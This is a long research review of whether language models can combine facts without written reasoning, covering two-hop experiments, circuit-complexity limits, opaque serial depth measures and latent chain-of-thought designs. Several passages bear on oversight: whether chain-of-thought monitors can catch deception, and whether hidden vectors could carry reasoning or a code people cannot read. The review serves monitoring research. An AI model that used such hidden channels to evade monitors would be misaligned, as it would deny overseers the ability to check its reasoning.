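Balesni and colleagues suspect that a document containing "Russ" and later "Showing" trains the model to predict the city directly from Russ, without using Hay. *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, a forum post about a revised version of the paper, drew the objection that the model might only associate each person with the cities in the same document. One of the authors sympathized with the view that the model's success "probably doesn't count as true reasoning".

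They had tried to make the shortcut harder by separating the two facts. Adding details about the couple, such as their heights, made little difference. Adding facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the loss remained better than chance. A reader of the post reran the version with three other triplets and reached about 25% accuracy in one training run, compared with about 5% in the paper, and took this as evidence of real two-hop reasoning. But a document about four couples mentions four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked one of its cities at random would also score 25%. In their birth-year test, Hu and colleagues found almost no benefit from putting both facts in one document.

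When the facts are in the prompt, success depends on the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. Guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. No other model in the comparison reliably did better than guessing.

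This kind of task is easy for a much stronger model. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a lookup table for every step, such as a list of physics laureates by year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model made no mistakes on chains of two or three lookups. Greenblatt notes that this requires no knowledge, because the model can match strings exactly at each step.

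### One invented fact and one known from pretraining

When Balesni and colleagues revised their study, they added an experiment that changed its conclusion. They wrote 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. Every fact linked an invented person to a real thing, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these facts alone, then asked it for something it had already learned about the real thing, such as the year Scala was released.

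The fine-tuned models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Their immediate answers to the two-hop questions were right about 20% of the time. If the models had always combined the facts they recalled, they would have been right close to 65% of the time, so they succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where they could have.

No document in pretraining could have linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the year of Scala's release. The loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on the same answers in shuffled order, which would not happen if the model were only guessing plausible years after training on a dataset about programming languages. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, number of passes over the data and use of paraphrases did not explain why this experiment succeeded where the one with two invented facts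 had failed.

The first version of the paper called the complete failure to combine separately learned facts the "Two-Hop Curse". It concluded that language models generally can't combine such facts without writing out their reasoning, and raised the possibility of a fundamental limitation like the Reversal Curse. The revised version removed the term from its title and concludes that models can combine two facts from separate documents as long as one of the facts comes from pretraining. The zero score for Russ and Hay still stands, but it now applies to facts learned in a particular way and is no longer evidence of a general inability. In the forum discussion, one author said they had expected something like the Reversal Curse and might have "over-updated a bit" when the results turned out differently.

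### Stored as an output, needed as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models struggle with these questions because the bridge entity, which links the two facts, is an output in one fact and an input in the other. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to turn "Russ" into an internal state that produces the output "Hay". Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when the word "Hay" enters at the first layer. To answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to use the first state in place of the one it would have after reading "Hay", and nothing in training made those two states alike.

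This would explain why a chain of thought helps, since a written "Hay" has the form that the second lookup requires. It would also explain why the model succeeds when both facts appear in the same document, if it learns a direct link from Russ to Showing from that document.

This explanation does not account for the Scala result. The model also learned Nadia's favourite language by fine-tuning, so it should have stored "Scala" as an output, and the second lookup should have failed as it did for Hay. When a reader asked why real facts should be different, the authors replied that they had no good explanation, but suggested that a bridge entity may have to occur in many facts, both as the answer and as the subject. Hay occurs in only two facts, whereas Scala must have appeared in both roles many times during pretraining.

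Some findings from small models are consistent with this. According to *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, transformers have to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if they can write out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers trained from scratch failed when they had seen the second fact only on its own, but could eventually answer when the first fact was the one they had seen only on its own. This result fits both experiments by Balesni and colleagues if pretraining gave the model practice at using facts about Scala as the second step. The idea that every fact must be learned twice fits the experiments less well, since the model had seen Nadia's preference only as a single fact.

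Balesni and colleagues did not test the reverse arrangement, with a real fact first and an invented one second. If the model needs practice at using a fact as the second step, it should do worse on this version than on the questions about Nadia.

### Training the model to store the bridge differently

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the explanation directly and derived a training method from it. In the main experiment, Shi fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts about real subjects. For example, a person might be given a new nationality, and the question would ask for the head of state of that person's country. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 51% to 54% of such questions about the original facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on the altered facts, accuracy was about 30%. Many of the wrong answers named the bridge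 entity, such as "Japan", instead of the head of state.

Shi then ran the original model on a sentence such as "This is about Japan", copied its internal state at "Japan", and inserted it into the fine-tuned model at the point where the question refers to the person's country. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from less than 30% to about 55%. The second lookup therefore still worked when given a suitable input, which fine-tuning had failed to provide.

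The training method adds two terms to the usual loss:

L = L(next token) + w × [L(read) + L(keep)]

L(read) measures how far the internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" is from the original model's state when it processes "Japan". L(keep) penalises changes to the internal state for the same phrase about other people. This approach resembles the failed remedy of Balesni and colleagues, who also pushed the internal state towards a target. They used the word's representations at the network's output and at the input to the first layer, whereas Shi uses the original model's state partway through the network, after it has processed the word.

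Shi also ran the method on the questions that combine invented people with real things. The table gives the accuracy of immediate answers.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the logit-lens loss of Balesni and colleagues | 22% | 20% |
| With their loss based on input vectors | 17% | 11% |
| With Shi's loss | 49% | 41% |
| No two-hop reasoning needed, because the question names the real thing | 67% | 66% |

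The 17% result is close to the original 20%, and the Qwen result shows that the effect is not limited to Llama. The improvement to 49% is good evidence that the form in which the model stores the bridge entity matters. Using a larger model did not remove the problem. In the experiment on altered facts, Qwen2.5-14B reached 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 30% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

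Shi's results come from one single-author preprint and cover only bridge entities that the model had learned about before fine-tuning. The method requires this because its target is the original model's representation of the word. Before fine-tuning, a model has no representation of "Hay" as a person who was born somewhere, so the results do not show how to make a model combine two invented facts.

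### Spurious failure

The experiment with Russ and Hay was designed to exclude spurious success, but it allows spurious failure, in which a model may have the ability being tested but fail because of something artificial in the test. The model learned about the invented spouses in a short fine-tuning run after pretraining, and they appear in far fewer contexts than almost any real person a model can talk about. Taking the zero as a measure of what models can do with their ordinary knowledge would therefore underestimate them.

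The mistake could matter for oversight because, as the post about the revised paper warns, the result for invented facts alone might suggest that developers can rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal everything important. The authors now recommend testing monitoring by giving AI agents complete tasks, having another model read the agents' chains of thought, and checking whether harmful behaviour goes undetected. They add that the facts an agent needs for deception may be in its prompt, or much more prominent in its weights than trivia about spouses.

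Tests on real facts avoid the artificial training but let models use shortcuts again. Balesni and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, on real two-hop questions for which the models knew both facts. They removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the question was missing. Without a chain of thought, the models got no questions right in more than half of the categories, but they did better in others. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the models succeeded in categories where both facts often appear in the same documents. They later extended the test to 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, and many still scored zero in most categories.

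### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues chose their questions more carefully to address this problem. One example asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because it has often seen the actress and the country together, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, and tried to remove those that a model could guess.

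The best models' performance on this stricter test depended on the type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, they combined the facts in about 80% of the cases where they knew both (a compositionality gap of about 20%). When it was a year, they did so in only about 5%. The models' internal states also contained traces of the bridge entity more often for the types of question they answered well.

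The difference may depend on how often the bridge appears both as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. There are only about 200 countries, and documents constantly name a country in answer to one question and then say something else about it. Years are also common in text, but fewer documents start from a year and give a fact about it. This is only a guess, but it fits the suggestion that a bridge entity has to occur in both roles. Evans's question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize has a year as its bridge, so it belongs to the type on which these models did very poorly.

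Models released in 2025 do considerably better on questions in which a number links the two facts. One question in Greenblatt's test is of the form "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few documents are likely to mention Tesla's death and radon together. Greenblatt also chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided phrases that a model may treat much like a name. "The 17th US president" occurs so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is close to a one-hop question.

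Without any aids, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 17%. When the prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, the scores rose to 60% and 31%, and Gemini answered about a third of the three-hop questions. GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions. Newer models are not always better, since Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

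The Gemini result is somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go straight to the answer, and counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service did not return the text. The unusual format could equally have lowered the score. The Claude results do not have this problem and also show a clear improvement over GPT-4.

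Some models' scores depend heavily on how well known the facts are. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A score for two-hop reasoning therefore depends partly on which facts the experimenter chooses.

Greenblatt's other experiments distinguish recalling two facts from using the result of one lookup in another. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao had asked on a forecasting site whether, by 2026, any language model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died without writing anything down. The model can look up both numbers, 92 and 76, at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct sum in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt then built a larger set of such sums, and a harder set in which the model must name the element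 whose atomic number equals the sum.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What is the sum of the two facts? | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Which element has that sum as its atomic number? | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Both models had aids when they got these scores. Opus saw each question repeated five times, and Gemini was given the count to 300. The harder set does not use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets do not match exactly. Even so, Opus 4.5 nearly always recalled and added two numbers but usually failed when it had to use the total to recall an element, although the names of the elements are well known. Recalling several facts at once seems to be much easier for these models than recalling one fact that depends on another.

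## Theoretical limits on one forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence in a single forward pass. Complexity theorists have proved theorems about this limit for very long inputs. More recently, safety researchers have tried to quantify it for particular models.

### Operations that depend on one another

Evans's calculation, 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))), takes four operations when worked from the inside out:

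99 × 576 = 57,024

34 + 57,024 = 57,058

84 − 57,058 = −56,974

28 × (−56,974) = −1,595,272

If each of these dependent operations took ten layers, a 30-layer model could not complete the chain in one pass, however wide its layers were.

However, the chain of four belongs to this method and not to the problem. Multiplying out the brackets turns the expression into

28 × (84 − 34) − (28 × 99) × 576

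A network could compute 84 − 34 = 50 and 28 × 99 = 2,772 at the same time. It could then compute 28 × 50 = 1,400 and 2,772 × 576 = 1,596,672 at the same time, and finally subtract. This takes five operations instead of four, but only three rounds. Proving that a problem is too deep for a network therefore requires ruling out every method with fewer rounds, not just showing that the usual method has many steps.

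### Chains of lookups

A chain of lookups is hard to shorten when the facts are in the weights, because each fact must be stored in a later layer than the one before it in the chain. A model could keep copies of each fact at several depths, but the copies take up capacity that could store other facts.

A model could also store direct links between the two ends of a chain, but the number of possible links grows quickly with the chain's length. With ten kinds of relation, each entity has ten single facts, 100 two-step combinations and 1,000 three-step ones.

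When the prompt lists the facts, a network can combine them in far fewer rounds. Suppose a prompt lists eight links in order, from A → B to H → I, and asks where the chain that starts at A ends. Each link has its own positions in the text, so attention can work on all of them at once. In the first round, each link joins the one before it, so H → I becomes G → I and F → G becomes E → G. In the second round, these two join to make E → I, while earlier positions produce A → E. The third round joins A → E and E → I into A → I. The number of links covered doubles each round, so a chain of k links takes about log₂ k rounds, or three for eight links and ten for a thousand.

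Doubling requires the links in the middle of the chain before the model can tell that they are relevant. Links given in the prompt are already present as vectors, but the network retrieves a fact stored in its weights only in response to a cue, and nothing in a question about A is a cue for G → H.

This argument shows what a suitably built network could do, but a trained network may not learn the method. In the birth-year test described earlier, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right only about half the time, even though their prompts contained just six short facts.

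### Circuits of fixed depth

Circuit complexity, a branch of computer science, offers a way to consider every possible method at once. A circuit is a network of gates, each taking some bits and outputting one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a set number of them are 1.

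A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The circuits can therefore use more gates on longer inputs, but not more sequential steps. Multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of numbers are both in TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a log-precision transformer can only solve problems in TC0. Log precision means that, for a prompt of n tokens, each stored value has a number of bits proportional to log n. Twenty bits can number a million tokens, so a stored value can point to any token, but a vector of such values cannot hold a copy of a long prompt. The proof also assumes that the feed-forward blocks need little memory to compute. Under these conditions,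 a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute each layer, so a circuit for a fixed number of layers also has fixed depth.

The result holds for uniform TC0, a stricter version of TC0 in which a single program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, each length could have its own circuit with the right answers built in, and the class would include problems no computer program can solve.

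Transformers process all positions in parallel, which makes it practical to train them on enormous amounts of text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this parallelism also limits what transformers can compute, because it keeps their computations shallow. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this proof treats rounding unrealistically. The proof assumes that the network adds a list of numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

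Li and colleagues proved that transformers with a fixed number of bits per number and rounding at every step stay within AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and therefore cannot count. AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s, so these transformers can't either. For log precision with rounding at every step, Li and colleagues proved the TC0 limit only for numbers without an exponent, and left open whether it holds for ordinary floating-point numbers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

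### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if it first writes roughly T tokens. In their construction, the model writes the output of one gate at a time. For example, a circuit might compute (NOT x₁) AND x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model first writes 1 for the NOT gate. In the next pass, attention retrieves this 1 and the value of x₂, the feed-forward block computes AND, and the model writes 1. Each written value enters at the first layer, so the model needs only a few layers to compute each gate, however deep the circuit is.

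If the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input length, this covers every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the input length. But the construction stores the circuit in the vectors that mark each token's position, and it needs a different network for each input length. It therefore proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

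A very short chain of thought does not expand the class of problems a model can solve. With log₂ n written bits, there are only n possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one consistent with the model's outputs. Filler tokens such as dots add room for parallel work but no layers, so a chain's content matters as well as its length.

In one of the problems separated by these results, the input lists a long series of shuffles of five objects, and the model has to say whether the objects end in their original order. A model that writes out steps can do this easily by recording the current order after each shuffle. Li and colleagues proved that a log-precision transformer without exponents cannot solve the problem in one pass for every input length, provided that TC0 is smaller than the class NC1. NC1 circuits have gates with only two inputs, but their depth may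 grow in proportion to log n. That depth is enough to combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

They also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. Without written steps, accuracy on the shuffles mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance for five objects. With written steps, the models could solve the task. Written steps also provide more information during training, so Li and colleagues trained another group of models to predict the same intermediate results without letting them read the results back. On the shuffles and two other serial tasks, models that could use their written steps did better than this group, and the difference was largest for networks with few layers. On sums modulo 7, which a network can compute in parallel, the group without written steps also did well at moderate lengths.

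### Conjectures and problems of ordinary size

Some of these theorems need no further assumption, while others depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

| Result | Conditions on the transformer | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC0 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Precision grows with log n | None |
| One pass cannot tell odd from even counts in long strings (Li and colleagues) | Fixed precision, rounding after each addition | None |
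| One pass cannot solve all systems of linear equations (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Precision grows with log n | Uniform TC0 is smaller than P |
| One pass cannot follow every long series of shuffles of five objects (Li and colleagues) | Precision grows with log n, no exponents | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| About T written steps are enough for any circuit with T gates (Li and colleagues) | Fixed precision, a different network for each input length | None |

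Even the unconditional results are little help in predicting how models will handle the questions people ask them. They apply only to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any real prompt. A network that combined shuffles in pairs would need ten rounds to combine a thousand of them. If each round took one layer, 80 layers would be enough for 2⁸⁰ shuffles, far more than any context window could hold. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that, despite their bounds, practical transformers could still solve hard problems when the input is fairly short. The negative results also concern exact solutions, so a model that is right in 99% of cases usually does not contradict them.

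The theorems do not explain why models fail on two-hop questions. Such a question takes two lookups however long the prompt is, so a model of fixed depth can have enough layers to do both.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a measure for particular models. Opaque serial depth is the length of a model's longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through anything a human can read. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth of a long written answer is that of the single forward pass with the longest context.

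Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what a layer is in an unfamiliar design. Combining two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, takes one step, and so does applying a function to a single number. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

The paper's worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a non-linear function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies, adds the four products in two rounds, and applies the function, which takes four steps. The output unit multiplies and adds four products in two rounds, which takes three steps. The total depth is nine.

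Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The limit on size rules out a giant table of ready-made answers. As with Evans's calculation, the shallowest method may be less obvious than the usual one, and finding it for a large network is practically impossible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, based on the network as its designers built it, which gives an upper bound on the network's depth. They do this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, using T for the number of tokens in the context.

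| Model | Upper bound | Value at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, the longest context is 32,768 tokens, so log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,370 + 120 = 4,490 steps. Doubling the context would add eight steps. These steps are as small as a single addition, so 4,490 of them do not amount to thousands of steps of reasoning. The bound also does not show how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

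Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound from a model's code. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some ways of merging operations.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't define precisely. They suggest two ways to judge readability. One is to test whether people, or other models acting for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate state alone. The other is to consider what training rewarded, since a state trained to imitate human text is more likely to be readable than one trained only to be useful to later layers.

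### The DiffusionGemma comparison

This judgement matters a lot for Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, rather than writing one token after another. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that humans cannot read directly.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth with the program of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If the states between revisions are unreadable, the longest chain runs through all the revisions, and the bound is 608,016. This is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. If the states are readable, the longest chain covers only one revision, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The higher figure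 assumes the maximum of 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that bound to about a third.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the vectors contain more than readable tokens can express. Each vector is an average of the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position. They removed the individual contributions of all but the eight most probable tokens, or of all tokens with a probability below 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The vectors therefore seem to carry little useful information beyond a short list of likely tokens.

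A model could still use a short list of tokens as a code that people can't read. On 800 prompts from real users, most of the tokens above a probability threshold matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. The lists of eight also contained many tokens with no clear meaning. Engels and colleagues attribute this to positions where the model was nearly certain of one token, which made the other seven arbitrary.

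This is good evidence for the lower figure in this model, but it may not apply to others. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards the representations of real tokens, and Engels and colleagues warn that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make such states much harder to read. Readable snapshots also do not fully explain how the model moves from one to the next, because every token in the block can change at each revision.

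The Gemma 4 figures also complicate Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, have lower depth than models that use all of them. Their evidence was a generic 28-layer design with a bound of 4,096. Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, has a bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Both are upper bounds from an automatic calculation, so the true depths could be in the opposite order.

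### Deciding before training what counts as readable

The test of DiffusionGemma needed a finished model, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a measure that developers could apply when they choose a design. They classify a model's intermediate outputs by where they come from. An output counts as readable if the model learned to produce it in pretraining on text or other human-made material, and if developers have not added outputs without a human meaning or changed the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

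Ordinary later training does not affect the result, so a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning gradually turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will remain. They recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

They also use more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

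L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and vectors of length 1,152, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful calculation gives 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the other definition. Figures from the two measures are therefore not comparable, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers report a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

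By this measure, none of the open models with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights in use. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have, depth would double only every three to four years.

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra's chain of thought is also much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is unclear.

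DiffusionGemma counts as deep under this standard because pretraining did not give the vectors it passes between revisions a clear human meaning. A diffusion model that passed on only tokens would count as shallow. Engels and colleagues see a successful test of the vectors as a reason to consider them readable. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such tests can fully replace a written chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

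They acknowledge a flaw in their measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs a long normalisation procedure twice on 16 numbers. These procedures add 12,200 steps to the longest path, but they use no learned weights and could hardly contain any reasoning.

### Designs that feed hidden states back

Some models avoid this limit by feeding internal states back to earlier layers without turning them into text. In COCONUT, a design from Meta, the final hidden state of one pass becomes the input to the first layer of the next. Like a written token, this state carries information to the next pass, but it carries far more. Researchers call a series of these steps a latent chain of thought. If a model takes 1,000 such steps before answering, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

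A looped transformer instead runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Two rounds through 60 layers are only about as deep as one round through 120, but developers can use many more rounds. Memory that stores internal states between conversations would remove any limit on depth based on the size of the network or the length of the text, because each new state can build on earlier ones.

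Passing a hidden state from token to token does not always add much depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally runs this way, but a circuit can also combine its updates in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The updates in a general recurrent network may not be possible to combine this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

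### What a latent chain of thought does in practice

Extra depth helps only if the model learns to use it during training. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) tested this with CODI, a method that trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, the network writes out its steps. In student mode, it produces a fixed number of hidden vectors (six in the main experiments) and then answers. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

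The task is a chain of updates in which each result feeds into the next:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

For the inputs 4, 9 and 3, the intermediate result is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next step gives 37 × 3 + 1 = 112, and the answer is the remainder, 12. Liang and Pan trained small three-layer transformers on such chains and examined the hidden vectors with the logit lens.

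With two updates, the model did work step by step. The intermediate result, 37 here, was readable in all six vectors. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan copied a hidden state between two problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results. Copying the state just before the first latent vector changed the answer to that of the other problem in 90% of cases. Copying the state at the fifth vector did so in only 0.5%, so the model apparently relied on the early vectors, even though the later ones still contained the number. The last input took a separate, direct route to the answer.

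With three updates, the model formed both intermediate results in most training runs. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Allowing more latent steps did not reliably produce a longer chain. Liang and Pan tried between one and 20 latent steps on problems with 31 updates and found the same pattern.

The model could do without the early results partly because taking the remainder after division by 50 can discard information. If the current value is 3 or 8 and the next input is 10, the products are 30 and 80, which both leave a remainder of 30. A few recent inputs therefore often determine most of the answer. When the divisor is a prime number, different values never lead to the same result after an update, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over sequences of up to 32 inputs.

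| Divisor | Written steps | Latent steps | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

The results for 48 and 49 support this explanation. Neither number is prime, but 31 of the 47 possible inputs merge values when the divisor is 48, while only 6 of the 48 inputs do when it is 49. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a non-arithmetic task where they directly controlled how many operations merged different states.

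The latent steps always helped compared with an immediate answer, but they fell far short of written steps when the task required the whole history. These were tiny networks trained with one particular method, so a large looped model might behave differently. Here, the late intermediate results depended more on the teacher than on the number of latent steps. When Liang and Pan trained the student without the written steps and without the teacher's internal states as a target, those results could no longer be read reliably.

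## Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts

Liang and Pan generated every training problem themselves, so they knew which intermediate results their networks needed. Other researchers have applied the same design to stored facts. They invent a world of people or abstract symbols and train a small transformer from random weights on that world alone. This lets them rule out memorised answers, as invented facts do in fine-tuning. They can also remove one fact from one role and train again, or save the weights at many points during training to see when an ability appears.

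These models resemble large ones only loosely. Most have 8 or 12 layers, and in several studies a fact is just three meaningless tokens. The experimenters also choose how often facts appear alone in the data and how often they appear in combination, which greatly affects the results.

### What a model can do with a biography

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people. Short biographies gave each person's date and city of birth, university, major, employer and employer's city. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 12-layer transformer on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people, and tested it on the same types of question about others. The training data included biographies of the people in the test, but no questions about them.

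As with Pangolin, rewording the training text helped. When each person had a single biography, the model correctly answered 9.7% of direct questions, such as where someone was born. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, it correctly answered more than 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li used this better-trained model to test operations on facts, so that poor recall would not explain the failures.

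Even simple retrieval depended partly on what the model had already written. It could give a full date such as October 2, 1996, yet fail when asked only for the year, which it had always seen after the month and day. When the biographies always named the employer before its city, the model answered well in that order but much worse when it had to give the city first.

Other tests required the model to recall a fact and perform an operation on it. Some used a person's month of birth, and others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 that Allen-Zhu and Li assigned to each of the 100 possible subjects (Communications scored 28). The table gives percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. The last column gives accuracy when the model wrote down the month or subject before answering.

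| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the luckiness score of this person's subject? | 1.0 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| What remains when that score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Is one person's subject luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
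| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

When the model wrote the fact first, most remaining errors came from recall. After training on 10,000 people, it wrote the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered the even-month question correctly when the month was right and guessed otherwise, its accuracy on that question would be 91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5%. Its actual accuracy was 94.2%.

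The model needed far more practice to answer immediately, without writing the fact first. After 10,000 examples, its accuracy at classifying months as odd or even had risen to just 75.9%, even though there are only twelve months. On the comparison of subjects, a larger model trained on data about 5 million people was still close to guessing after 2.5 million examples. Practice with the fact written first did little to improve immediate answers. The model did learn to give a subject's luckiness score, which Allen-Zhu and Li regard as rephrasing because every subject has its own score.

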